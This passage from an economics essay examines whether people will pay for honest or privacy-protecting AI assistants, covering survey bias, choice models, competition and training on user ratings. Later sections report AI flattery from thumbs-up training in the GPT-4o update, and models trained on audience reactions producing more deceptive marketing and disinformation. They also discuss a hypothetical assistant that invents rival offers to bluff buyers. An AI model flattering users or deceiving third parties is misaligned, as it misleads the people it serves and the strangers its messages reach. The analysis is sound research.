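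Other methods use real money. As in PRISM-X, people do best by bidding truthfully in two common ones, because their bid does not set the price they pay. In a *Vickrey auction*, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The *Becker–DeGroot–Marschak lottery* replaces the other bidders with a random price, and each person buys at that price if it is no higher than their bid. In a choice experiment, researchers can also tell participants that one of their choices, picked at random, will be binding.

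All these methods need a product that the researchers can hand over, and so does a field test. In a field test, a company offers the product to ordinary customers at different prices and counts sales, as the supermarkets did with Fair Trade coffee. This is the closest method to a real launch because customers have to notice the ethical feature for themselves.

### How much people overstate

Researchers measure hypothetical bias by dividing the average amount people say they would pay by the average amount people pay when the money is real. A ratio of 1.5 means that people overstate by 50%. A *meta-analysis* combines such ratios from many experiments.

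In an influential early meta-analysis of 29 studies, published in 2001, List and Gallet put the ratio of hypothetical to real values at about three, as Stefani, Scarpa and Lombardi recount in *An addendum to: a meta-analysis of hypothetical bias in stated preference valuation* (2014). But Murphy, Allen and colleagues report in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005) that some of those studies asked the hypothetical and real questions in different ways, so their ratios also included the effect of changing the method.

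Murphy and colleagues kept only studies that used the same method to measure what people said they would pay and what they actually paid. These 28 studies gave 83 ratios of stated to actual value, ranging from 0.76 to 25.08. The median ratio was 1.35 and the mean was 2.60, but the largest ratio alone raised the mean from about 2.33. The median is therefore a better first guess for a new product, although that product could turn out to be an extreme case.

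Later reviews also found that people say they will spend more than they do. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) covered 131 studies, in which stated spending averaged almost twice real spending, according to *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018). Hu told Crane that this could be an underestimate, because the "real" spending took place in experiments that only imitated a shop or a charity. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) collected 462 ratios of stated to real spending, with a mean of 2.11 and a median of 1.41. About nine in ten were below four.

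Schmidt and Bijmolt looked only at consumer goods and services, and found a much lower average ratio of stated to actual willingness to pay, 1.21. In 16 of their 115 comparisons, people understated what they would pay.

The 1.21 may be too low because of an error with logarithms. Schmidt and Bijmolt say they averaged the natural logarithms of the ratios, got 0.1889, and converted this back to 1.21. But they also report logarithms for two extreme results they excluded, and these appear to be base-10. In one, people said they would pay $109 but paid $12, a ratio of 9.08. The natural logarithm of 9.08 is 2.21, but the paper gives 0.9582, which is the base-10 logarithm. The other excluded result has the same discrepancy. If the error affects only those two figures, 1.21 is correct. If the whole analysis used base-10 logarithms, the average ratio would be about 1.54, which is closer to what the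 other reviews found.

| Review | Studies | Average ratio | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 | About 3 | – |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 | 2.60 | 1.35 |
| Penn and Hu | 131 | Almost 2 | – |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 | 2.11 | 1.41 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 | 1.21, or perhaps 1.54 | – |

The ratio also tends to be higher for larger amounts. In the simplest model that Murphy and colleagues fitted, a stated value of $h$ dollars predicts a real value of

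$$r = \exp\left(0.199 + 0.498\ln h + 0.046(\ln h)^2\right).$$

The equation predicts that people who say they would pay $7.18 will actually pay $3.89, a ratio of 1.84, and that people who say $26.55 will pay $10.24, a ratio of 2.59. The paper also reports essentially no bias at a stated $10, which doesn't fit this equation and presumably comes from a version with more variables. In both versions, the bias grows with the stated amount, and Schmidt and Bijmolt also found somewhat more bias for more valuable products. This may be because people who aren't paying can ignore their budget, which matters more for expensive things.

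The reviews seem to disagree about whether choice experiments help, but both could be right because they studied different goods and classified questions differently. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose among options than when they named a price, while Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods overstated real values by about 11% more than direct questions did. Murphy and colleagues counted a yes-or-no question about a single price as a choice, whereas Schmidt and Bijmolt counted it as a direct question. Zou's experiment used an indirect method, the kind that did worse in Schmidt and Bijmolt's comparison.

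Schmidt and Bijmolt allowed for other differences between studies and found that people's overstatement of what they would pay was no greater for innovations than for established products. This is reassuring for a company with a new product, but it doesn't show how many people will hear about the product or get round to buying it.

### Correcting the answers

Researchers can reduce the bias in several ways. The simplest is a warning script, which economists call *cheap talk*. Before the question, respondents read that people in surveys often overstate what they would pay, and are asked to try not to. In a *certainty follow-up*, people who say yes then rate how sure they are, and the researcher counts only the confident ones. Researchers can also make the answers *consequential*, for example by telling people that a company will use the survey to decide what to sell.

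Crane reports that in Penn and Hu's analysis, warning scripts reduced the difference between stated and real spending by 41%, consequentiality reduced it by 95%, and certainty follow-ups reduced it by 99%. If people say they would pay $20 but would really pay $10, the warning would lower the stated amount to $15.90, and the follow-up would lower it to $10.10.

The last two figures look too good to rely on. In Atozou and colleagues' data, answers corrected in some way still had a mean ratio of 1.42, versus 2.52 for uncorrected ones. The medians were 1.08 and 1.58, so corrected surveys were typically close but sometimes badly wrong. The corrected and uncorrected answers come from different studies of different goods, which may explain part of the gap between them.

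Another weakness of certainty follow-ups is that the forecast depends on the chosen cut-off. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say they would pay $22 for an honest assistant. Of those 60, 35 rate their certainty at eight or more out of ten, and 20 rate it at nine or more. The forecast is then 35% with a cut-off of eight and 20% with a cut-off of nine. Real sales data can show which cut-off works best, but a company with a new product has none, and a cut-off that worked for another product may be too strict or too lenient for this one.

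A survey answer is only reliable when it commits the person to something. Without that commitment, people can have a reason to exaggerate or understate their interest if they think their answers will affect what a company does. If Dana believes that enough yes answers will persuade the company to offer an honest assistant, she may as well say yes, because she can decide later whether to buy it. If she thinks the company will use the answers to set the price, she has a reason to understate how much she would pay.

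Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, found that warnings work better when the bias is large to begin with, when they come with a reminder about the respondent's budget, and when the survey is about public goods, such as clean air, that benefit people whether or not they pay. Warnings may therefore be more useful in a survey about honest assistants than in one about ordinary software.

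Researchers can also ask what other people would pay, as Lusk and Norwood did, but respondents who are too cynical about others will make demand look too low.

### Turning choices into dollars

Zou's survey shows how researchers get from choices to dollar values. Zou, who works at the company Profound, assumed that the appeal of plan $j$ to respondent $i$, which economists call its utility, is

$$U_{ij} = \beta_R R_j + \beta_T T_j + \beta_A A_j + \beta_P P_j + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

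Here $R_j$ is 1 if human reviewers read the conversations and 0 if they don't. $T_j$ and $A_j$ do the same for training on conversations and for sponsored answers, and $P_j$ is the monthly price. Each $\beta$ measures how much its feature adds to the plan's appeal, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ covers everything else that influenced the choice. If $V_j$ is the utility without $\varepsilon_{ij}$, the probability of choosing plan 1 over plan 2 is

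$$\Pr(1) = \frac{e^{V_1}}{e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}}.$$

This is a *conditional logit* model. The researcher looks for the values of $\beta$ that best fit the choices people made.

Now suppose a company adds human review to a plan and changes the price by $\Delta P$ so that the plan is exactly as appealing as before. Then

$$\beta_R + \beta_P\,\Delta P = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad \Delta P = -\frac{\beta_R}{\beta_P}.$$

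People dislike both human review and higher prices, so both coefficients are negative and $\Delta P$ is a price cut. The size of that cut, $\beta_R/\beta_P$, is what people would pay to avoid human review. If the researcher had instead set $R_j$ to 1 for plans *without* human review, the coefficient on $R_j$ would be positive and willingness to pay would be $-\beta_R/\beta_P$.

In Zou's data, each extra dollar lowered a plan's chance of being chosen by about one percentage point. For two evenly matched plans, this implies that $\beta_P$ is about −0.04. Multiplying $\beta_P$ by the $11.20 a month that people would pay to avoid human review gives a $\beta_R$ of about −0.45.

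The table applies several published corrections to Zou's three values. The last column uses Murphy and colleagues' equation.

| Feature to avoid | Stated value per month | Divided by 1.21 | Divided by 1.35 | Divided by 2.60 | From the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | $11.20 | $9.26 | $8.30 | $4.31 | $5.32 |
| Sponsored answers | $6.46 | $5.34 | $4.79 | $2.48 | $3.63 |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.45 | $2.20 | $1.14 | $2.22 |

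Depending on the correction, avoiding human review is worth between about $4 and $9 a month. Dividing every amount by the same ratio keeps the features' relative values the same, but the equation narrows the gaps between them because it reduces large amounts by a larger proportion. It is also unclear whether to enter the monthly or yearly amount for a subscription. If people think of $11.20 a month as $134 a year, the equation reduces it to about $42 a year, or $3.50 a month.

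Even these figures could be too high, because Zou's respondents hardly reacted to price. If half of them would choose a $20 plan, raising its price by $2 would reduce that share to about 48%, a loss of 4% of its customers. Egan and colleagues' estimates from card payments imply that the same increase would cut real subscriptions by 46%. The comparison is rough because real subscribers can stop paying for AI altogether, whereas Zou's estimates leave out the choices in which people picked neither plan. But if respondents gave price less weight because the money wasn't theirs, $\beta_P$ is too close to zero and all three values are too high. If the true $\beta_P$ were twice as large, $11.20 would become $5.60. Carelessness about every feature, not just price, would distort the values less, because it would shrink all the coefficients and leave their ratios about the same.

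### From an average to a market share

Even if $8.30 is the correct average value that customers place on avoiding human review, a company can't work out from it how many would pay $5 for the feature. If every customer values it at $8.30, they all would. If a tenth of customers value it at $83 and the rest at nothing, the average is the same but only a tenth would pay.

People value AI very unevenly. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a sum between $1 and $500. Users would need $124.50 on average, but half would accept about $11 or less. The fitted curve implies that only about a quarter would need at least the average. This uneven spread matters more here than the dollar amounts, which are hypothetical. People also usually demand more to give something up than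 they would pay to get it.

Zou's model gives every respondent the same coefficients, so it can't show this unevenness directly, but comparing tasks shows some of it. Respondents valued avoiding human review at $9.45 a month for tasks they did not consider sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. A company might therefore sell the feature mainly to people who discuss their health or their marriage with an assistant.

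The model can produce unrealistic forecasts if applied mechanically. With the coefficients above, a plan without human review would get 41% of choices even if it cost $20 more than an otherwise identical plan with review. Yet only 18% of Zou's respondents had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. People in the experiment compared two plans with their privacy terms side by side, whereas many people in the market use a free assistant and don't know its terms.

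Hypothetical answers also exaggerate how widely valuations vary. Stefani and colleagues found that the standard deviation (spread) of real valuations averaged about 0.6 times that of hypothetical ones. Dividing everyone's answer by 1.35 would reduce the spread only to 0.74 times its original size. A forecast made that way could still include too many people at the top of the range, the customers on whom an expensive ethical product depends. The spread tended to shrink more in studies where the average fell more, so a company cannot apply 0.6 to every survey.

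### Constraints that protect other people

All three features in Zou's experiment protect the user, so a constraint like the one on Dana's honest assistant needs different terms in the equation:

$$U_{ij} = \beta_H H_j + \beta_E E_{ij} + \beta_P P_j + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $H_j$ is 1 if the assistant is honest towards third parties and $E_{ij}$ is what the user expects to earn with it. If a dollar of income matters as much as a dollar of price, then $\beta_E = -\beta_P$, and the most that someone will pay for the honest assistant is $-\beta_H/\beta_P$ minus the lost earnings $g$. Nothing in Zou's results tells us $\beta_H$.

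The coefficient could even be negative for some people. Almost nobody wants human reviewers in their conversations, but some users may resent an assistant that puts honesty above their instructions, even when they gain nothing from bluffing. If half of users would pay $5 for honesty and the other half would pay $5 to avoid it, the average value is zero. A company looking only at the average would conclude that nobody cares, although each kind of assistant could win half the market.

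It isn't clear whether people overstate more when the benefit goes to others. Some meta-analyses found more bias for public goods than for private ones, but at least one found less. In Atozou and colleagues' data, the medians were almost the same, at 1.39 for public goods and 1.41 for private ones. An honest assistant is an unusual mixture of the two, because people buy it privately while much of the benefit goes to strangers. Respondents' desire to look good could inflate their answers further. A ratio of 1.35 is therefore a weaker guide here than for privacy.

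Recent surveys of AI agents don't cover conflicts between the user and somebody on the other side of a deal. For example, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 Americans about agents that would handle everyday tasks, including what they would pay and whether the agent would serve their interests or its provider's.

### A study that would forecast demand

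Researchers could forecast demand better by studying people who stand to gain from a dishonest assistant and have to pay for an honest one. They could recruit people who already sell second-hand goods online and have them sell real items to other participants in a marketplace set up for the study. The buyers would agree in advance to deal with assistants that may bluff, so the study would not deceive the public.

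The first step is to measure how much money sellers lose by using an honest assistant. Researchers would randomly assign each seller one of two assistants for two weeks. The assistants would be identical except that one never told buyers anything false, while the other invented rival offers when this was likely to raise the price. The researchers would then tell all the sellers the difference in average earnings between the two groups, $g$.

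They would then randomly divide the sellers into two groups. The first would say whether an honest assistant is the right kind to build, how likely they would be to buy one, and which assistant they would choose at each of several prices. Half of this group would also get a warning script and a certainty follow-up. The second group would make the same choices for real. One choice, picked at random, would determine which assistant they got for the next month and how much they paid from their earnings. Separate groups matter because Schmidt and Bijmolt found a larger bias in studies where the same people answered both the hypothetical and the real question.

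The honest assistant should be priced from $10 more than the other assistant to $10 less, since some sellers may want to be paid to give up bluffing. Sellers should also be able to choose neither. The share who pick the honest assistant at each price difference forms a demand curve for honesty, which shows whether a minority strongly prefer it or many people mildly prefer it. With 400 sellers in the real-money group, the margin of error for each share would be at most about five percentage points. Comparing the two groups would measure the hypothetical bias for this constraint and show whether the corrections remove it.

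Two additions would make the forecast more realistic. The researchers could repay honest sellers a random share of the income they lose, to test whether people mind losing $5 in sales as much as paying $5 more. They could also let sellers switch or cancel every month for three months, because a seller who chooses honesty on the first day may tire of it after losing a few sales.

The last step is a field test with a real company. The company shouldn't test lies on the public, but it could test a milder constraint, such as an assistant that mentions a scratch on a table before the buyer asks. The researchers would first repeat the survey and the real-money choices for this constraint and publish a sales forecast. The company would then offer the assistant to randomly chosen customers at different prices, alongside one that mentions the scratch only when asked. If the forecast was close to actual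 sales, the company could use a cheaper survey for its next constraint and correct the answers with a ratio measured on AI assistants, instead of one from experiments with electric juicers and baseball cards.

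## When a market favours self-serving settings

Suppose such a study worked perfectly, and a company knew that 30 out of every 100 sellers like Dana would choose an honest assistant at the going price. The company still wouldn't know whether an honest assistant could stay on the market, or how much bluffing there would be. The fourth premise of the argument from approval to adoption is that markets follow individual demand. That depends on what it costs to offer a second product, how companies compete, and who does the buying.

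### Thirty users out of a hundred

Suppose 100 online sellers can choose between two assistants that each cost $20 a month. One bluffs, and the other is honest but earns its user $2 a month less. Thirty sellers value honesty at $5 a month and the other 70 value it at 50 cents, so 30 buy the honest assistant and 70 buy the one that bluffs.

Serving each user costs a company $15 a month, which leaves a margin of $5 per user. Keeping a product on the market costs another $100 a month, however many people use it. With 30 users, the honest company makes 30 × $5 − $100 = $50 a month, and with 70, its rival makes 70 × $5 − $100 = $250, so both survive. An ethical product can stay on sale for years with a minority of customers, as cage-free eggs did in California.

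The sellers' customers do less well. If each bluffing assistant costs them $3 a month in inflated prices and lost bargains, the 70 sellers cause $210 of harm, only 30% less than the $300 customers would suffer if everybody bluffed. None of the 70 has a reason to be honest, even though honesty would cost each of them only $2 and prevent $3 of harm.

If the fixed cost rises from $100 to $250 a month, only the bluffing assistant is worth offering. The honest company can charge its keen customers up to $23, because they value honesty at $3 more than it costs them in earnings. Even at that price, it makes $8 on each of 30 customers, or $240 a month, and so loses $10 a month after the fixed cost.

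Entering the market first would not protect the honest company. With all 100 sellers as customers, it could cut its price to $17.50 without losing money. Even then, a bluffing rival could charge just under $19, attract the 70, and make almost $30 a month after fixed costs.

What happens to the harm then depends on how the surviving product works.

| What is on sale | Sellers whose assistant bluffs | Monthly harm to others |
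|---|---|---|
| Both assistants | 70 | $210 |
| Only one that bluffs whenever it helps a sale | 100, if everyone stays | $300 |
| Only one that bluffs when the user asks | 70 | $210 |
| Only the honest one | 0 | $0 |

In the third row, the 30 sellers who care about honesty never ask for a bluff. A self-serving default can therefore do more damage than a self-serving option, even if the same people buy both.

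AI companies seem closer to the $100 case than the $250 one. A car maker needs engineers and safety tests for each version of a car, but Naveed and Fain made four versions of the same model just by changing its instructions. A company can therefore offer strict and loose settings of one model at very little extra cost, although constraints that developers train into the model cost more to vary. Still, the example suggests that constrained AI is unlikely to disappear for lack of customers, and it also shows why its survival should not reassure the people on the other side of the deal.

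### Companies that would rather behave well

The companies in the example care only about profit, but Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, considers owners who value ethical conduct and are willing to give up some income for it. If one firm cuts its costs by employing children, it can lower its prices, which reduces its competitors' incomes. Owners give up less income for ethical conduct when they are poorer, so some of these competitors start hiring children too, even though they are no greedier than before.

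This argument applies better to the customers of AI companies than to the companies themselves, because bluffing does not make an assistant cheaper to run. If other furniture sellers earn more by bluffing, they can afford to undercut Dana on honest listings, and her income falls. She may then be willing to pay only $1 a month for the honesty she had valued at $2. Surveys that measure willingness to pay before such competition begins could therefore overstate later demand.

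Shleifer assumes that shoppers mostly want cheap shoes and don't care who makes them. He also expects moral pressure to work better on firms with comfortable profits, such as Nike, than on subcontractors struggling to survive. He is more hopeful about the long run, because competition makes societies richer and richer people will pay more for ethical conduct. Bartling, Valero and Weber found some support for this in a laboratory market, where raising consumers' incomes increased the share of responsible purchases. However, this growth takes decades, so it does little to help a company that has to keep its customers this year.

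Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, challenge the idea that fiercer competition makes ethical suppliers behave worse. Their result applies even when customers prefer the unethical product. In a simple version, a supplier chooses a price $p$ and a level of ethics $a$. The ethics cost each customer $\varphi(a)$, so customers respond to the total $\hat p = p + \varphi(a)$. Let $c(a)$ be the cost of supplying one customer, $W(a)$ the effect on everyone else per customer, and $\alpha$ the weight the supplier gives to that effect. The supplier then maximises

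$$\big[\,p - c(a) + \alpha W(a)\,\big]\,D(\hat p) = \big[\,\hat p - \varphi(a) - c(a) + \alpha W(a)\,\big]\,D(\hat p),$$

where $D$ is the number of customers. For any total price $\hat p$, the best choice of $a$ is the one that maximises $\alpha W(a) - \varphi(a) - c(a)$. Demand does not appear in that expression, so it makes no difference how readily customers leave for a rival.

When competition is fierce, an ethical supplier loses more customers, but profit margins are also thinner, so each lost customer matters less. These two effects cancel out. If honesty costs users $2 and prevents $3 of harm, a supplier will choose it whenever $3\alpha > 2$, meaning that it cares about a dollar of harm to strangers more than two thirds as much as a dollar of its own money. A supplier that cares less will sell the bluffing assistant even if it has hardly any competition.

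This result depends on flexible prices, because the honest supplier keeps its customers by charging them $2 less. Dewatripont and Tirole show that if prices are fixed and customers prefer unethical conduct, more competition does make suppliers less ethical. That exception matters a great deal for AI, because most people use assistants for free, and a company can't cut the price of a free assistant. It could offer longer conversations or a better model instead, but these are clumsy substitutes for a discount. The result also fails for very ethical suppliers in a fiercely competitive market, who may be unable to cut their prices enough without making a loss.

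### Buyers who care about the harm

Competition can work in the opposite direction if buyers want the ethical feature. Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues (2023), in *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*, model car makers that sell nearly identical cars and would like to escape a price war. If drivers dislike polluting, a company can escape by inventing a cleaner car. The chance that it succeeds depends on how much it invests, and the most profitable choice is

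$$z = \frac{\Delta}{\kappa}\left(1 - \gamma^{-\delta}\right).$$

Here $\Delta$ measures competition, from ½ when the two leading firms collude to 1 when they compete freely. $\kappa$ is the difficulty of the research, $\gamma$ is how many times cleaner the new car is, and $\delta$ is how much drivers care about their own pollution. Suppose the new car is twice as clean ($\gamma = 2$), with $\delta = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 0.5$. The chance of a cleaner car is about 29% if the firms collude and 59% if they compete. If drivers don't care at all ($\delta = 0$), the chance is zero at any level of competition.

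Aghion and colleagues tested this with the patents of 7,060 car-industry firms across 25 countries. Between 1998–2002 and 2008–2012, firms more exposed to growing environmental concern shifted further towards clean patents, especially where competition was strong. A realistic increase in both concern and competition had about the same effect as a 17% rise in fuel prices. Companies pay for patents, so this is better evidence than what executives say about their values, though it doesn't measure sales.

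In the model, every driver cares equally about the environment. Assistants for online sellers would have two groups of customers, and a company could escape a price war by building an assistant that is either more trustworthy or better at bluffing. Competition should therefore be good for privacy, which nearly every user wants, but much less reliable for constraints that most users would pay to avoid.

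Even buyers who care may find that their purchases achieve less than they expect. Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi (2024), in *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers*, point out that when one person buys less meat, the price falls by a minute amount and everybody else buys slightly more. The share of the reduction that remains is

$$\frac{S'}{S' - D'},$$

where $S'$ and $D'$ are the changes in supply and demand when the price rises by one unit. If a $1 rise would increase supply by three tonnes and cut demand by one, then giving up a kilogram of meat reduces total consumption by only 750 grams. The size of the market makes no difference, because in a larger market the price moves less but more people respond to it.

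The result is more discouraging when a clean product and a dirty one are perfect substitutes. If everyone else buys whichever is cheaper, a person who switches to the clean product raises its price slightly, which leads somebody else to buy the dirty one. The switch achieves nothing, so even a buyer who cares may as well take the cheaper product. Both then sell at the same price, and the market looks the same as it would if nobody cared. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that observers who see this may think consumers are selfish and so underestimate support for regulation.

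This problem is probably minor for AI subscriptions, because a software company can usually serve one more customer at about the same cost. If Dana moves to the honest assistant, its price stays at $20 and nobody has to leave to make room for her. The problem is serious when suppliers can't easily expand, as with electricity from a dam, and a shortage of computing power could put AI companies in a similar position.

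Many people don't reason this way. Kaufmann and colleagues asked 2,000 American consumers how a change in their own consumption, such as using 200 fewer gallons of fuel, would affect the world's total. Of these, 54% expected the total to change by the same amount, and 38% expected a smaller effect or none. These answers are more hopeful than those in Devinney and colleagues' interviews, where people often said that they could do nothing. But some of the 54% may just have been doing the obvious subtraction.

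### Mice, surgery and vaccines

Armin Falk and Nora Szech ran the best-known experiment on whether markets make people behave worse. Some participants in Bonn chose between receiving €10 and saving a laboratory mouse that would otherwise be killed. Others bargained in pairs over how to split €20, and if they agreed, a mouse died. The decisions determined whether real mice lived or died, and participants first watched a video of mice dying from gas.

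*Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) reports that 46% of those who decided alone took the €10, while 72% of sellers in the bargaining version would accept €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. One of their explanations, given in the University of Bonn's announcement *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), is that people in a market can tell themselves "If I don't buy or sell, someone else will."

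Bartling and colleagues noticed that the people who decided alone did so once, but the bargainers played ten rounds. Each bargainer's result was the lowest price they accepted in any round, so they had ten chances to give in. To separate the effect of bargaining from that of repetition, Bartling and colleagues ran one-round and ten-round versions of both situations with 604 participants in Zurich. In these versions, taking the money meant the researchers would not donate 60 Swiss francs for a leprosy patient's surgery in India.

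| Would accept 10 francs or less | Deciding alone | Bargaining in a market |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 41.2% | 41.8% |
| Ten rounds, lowest price | 69.4% | 74.5% |
| Ten rounds, median price | 57.1% | 56.6% |

Comparing 41.2% with 74.5% reproduces the original result almost exactly. But when the number of rounds is the same, the market makes no significant difference. Repetition made people more selfish in both settings, mostly because about 60% of those deciding alone changed their price between rounds and were generous in some but not others.

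The design of an AI assistant's settings affects how often a seller has to choose honesty. If the assistant has a switch for bluffing, the seller makes that choice with every message, and may leave the switch off for 20 messages and turn it on for the 21st. Subscribing to an assistant without the switch reduces this to one decision a month, when the subscription renews.

In both experiments, one person's refusal to trade could save a mouse or pay for surgery. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman tested markets with and without that power. Each trade cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. In one market, each person could trade only one unit per period, so anyone who refused reduced the total number of trades. In another, any trader could serve the whole market, so others could make every trade that one person turned down.

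In the first market, 16% of participants tried to make trades that brought them a tiny gain and did comparatively great harm. In the second, 83% did, and overall trading was what it would have been if nobody had cared about the vaccines. In a third market, where people could trade three units but a refusal still mattered, 32% did. Participants considered trading about equally inappropriate in all the markets, so their standards had hardly changed, but they had stopped acting on them. The more replaceable they believed they were, the more they traded.

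Companies that sell AI are in a similar position to the traders in the second market, because a large company can take on almost any customer that a rival refuses, as OpenAI did when Anthropic turned down the Pentagon. Anthropic still refused, knowing it had competitors. Unlike an anonymous trader in a laboratory, a company with a public reputation may expect a refusal to win it customers and staff.

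These markets offered no ethical product to buy. In the experiment closest to the example of the two assistants, run by Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao in 2015, sellers could offer either a fair product or a cheaper one that harmed a third party. Ziegler and colleagues report that both products stayed on the market. Swiss participants made the fair choice 14 percentage points less often in the market than when they decided alone, though this difference was not consistently significant. The drop was slightly larger among Chinese participants.

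No single experiment of this kind deserves much weight. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, combined 45 experimental designs from different research teams testing whether competition affects moral behaviour. The results varied between designs much more than chance would explain. A forecast for AI should therefore rely less on whether markets corrupt people in general and more on specific features of the market, such as whether one company's refusal to offer self-serving settings changes anything.

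### Training a model on user ratings

Customers usually influence a product by choosing whether to buy it. They influence AI more directly, because companies train models on people's ratings. In the standard method, people compare two answers and pick the better one, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like those they picked. If people prefer flattering answers, the model may learn to flatter without anyone at the company deciding that it should.

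Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this favours whatever pleases a user at the end of a single exchange. Effects that appear weeks later, such as regret over a decision, rarely reach the training data. Retention targets and charging by usage have the same effect. Harm or benefit to other people is also mostly missing from the data, because the person who asks for an answer is the one who rates it. If Dana gives a thumbs-up to a message that invents a rival offer, the buyer who overpaid because of it cannot rate the message.

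Raters prefer agreement less strongly than this account might suggest. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large sets of human ratings. In votes from Chatbot Arena, the winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one in 28.4% of comparisons and less agreeable in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. The gap was 10.6 points in ratings Anthropic collected from paid workers, and only 1.5 points in a set designed to represent diverse values in five countries.

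Much of this preference was for agreement that the user deserved, but the preference is worrying when the user is wrong. When users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships, the gap rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena. In the most diverse set it was −2.3 points, meaning raters slightly preferred to see the user corrected. The result depends on who does the rating and what the company asks them to judge, so a company that wants a less flattering model can start by choosing different raters.

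A weak preference can still have a strong effect if a company trains only one model. In Chatbot Arena comparisons where one answer was more agreeable than the other, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time. If two products were on sale, 59 out of 100 people could have the agreeable assistant and 41 the other. A single model trained only to win as many comparisons as possible, with no way to tell users apart, would give all 100 people the agreeable answers. The training method would then have the same effect as a high fixed cost, leaving only one version on sale.

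Personalisation seems to add agreement in practice, though it could in principle serve both groups. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points across 14 models. Companies also use AI models as judges in training, and telling such a judge to value qualities like empathy and social harmony raised inappropriate agreement in a small model by about three points. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it.

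### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon began posting examples of the model praising terrible ideas and endorsing people's doubts and anger. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because standard evaluations looked good and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it.

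The episode supports both sides of the argument. The more flattering model did better on ordinary commercial measurements, and OpenAI released it despite its own testers' doubts. Public ridicule then made the company withdraw it within days, much faster than any regulator could have acted. It also isn't clear that most customers disliked the update, because those who complained loudly may not have been typical of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

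Anderson and colleagues note that users complained when the assistant was too affirming and again when it became cold. The second set of complaints came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Some users mourned the older model so vocally that the company brought it back for subscribers.

Reputational pressure worked against the April update because users could see the flattery in their own conversations and found it embarrassing. It would work less well against an assistant that deceives other people. Dana's buyers, for example, don't know that the rival offer is false, and Dana has no reason to post the message online.

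### Models trained to win customers and votes

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University tested a case much closer to Dana's. They had language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. They trained the models on a simulated audience's reactions to make the messages more successful, but did not ask the models to lie.

The trained models sold 6.3% more, and their pitches contained 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In the elections, vote share rose by 4.9%, disinformation by 22.3% and populist rhetoric by 12.5%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. This happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

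The audiences were language models playing customers and voters, and they couldn't look up the facts, return a faulty product or remember who had misled them. Real customers can do all three, so training on real sales over several months might reward honesty more. The trained models were also small, and stronger ones may follow the instruction to be truthful more reliably.

Even so, the experiment shows a weakness in the example of the two assistants, which assumed that sellers choose whether their assistant bluffs. If a company trains an assistant on completed sales, all 100 sellers, including the 30 who would have paid to avoid bluffing, may end up with one that misleads buyers. They may never find out, because they see only a small increase in sales. The outcome would then be worse than one would expect from individual demand.

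### Businesses as buyers

The best argument against the fourth premise starts with businesses, which also buy AI and can lose more money from a lie than they make from it. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The award was only about 800 Canadian dollars, but the principle that a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers applies to every conversation the chatbot has.

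Liability can turn the cost of a constraint into a saving. If a bluff earns a company $5 but carries a 1 in 200 chance of a $2,000 claim, the company loses $5 per bluff on average. In the condition for a purchase, $g$ is then −$5, and even a company that cares nothing for honesty should pay up to $5 more for an honest assistant. A large firm also leaves a written record of thousands of similar conversations, which makes a pattern of deception easier to prove. Liability gives Dana less reason to pay for honesty, because she sells only a few tables a month and hardly any of her buyers would sue.

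Unlike individuals, large buyers also have lawyers and security staff who can read the contract, test the product before signing, and insist on changes. One procurement department may choose an assistant for 50,000 employees, most of whom would never have compared privacy policies. Because the employer pays for the assistant and bears the legal risk, an employee's annoyance at refusals may influence the choice less than it would for a personal subscription.

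Figures on business spending are compatible with this but don't establish it. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on language models, compared with 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. Anthropic's share of American consumers was far smaller. So Anthropic, which is known for the limits it sets, was doing best among the buyers with the most to lose from a badly behaved model.

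But Claude was also especially popular for writing code, which is enough to explain it. In a survey Menlo published earlier that year, companies changed models mainly for better performance, and only 11% had switched suppliers in the previous 12 months. Such loyalty would protect a constrained supplier from losing customers over an occasional refusal, but it would protect a less scrupulous supplier equally well.

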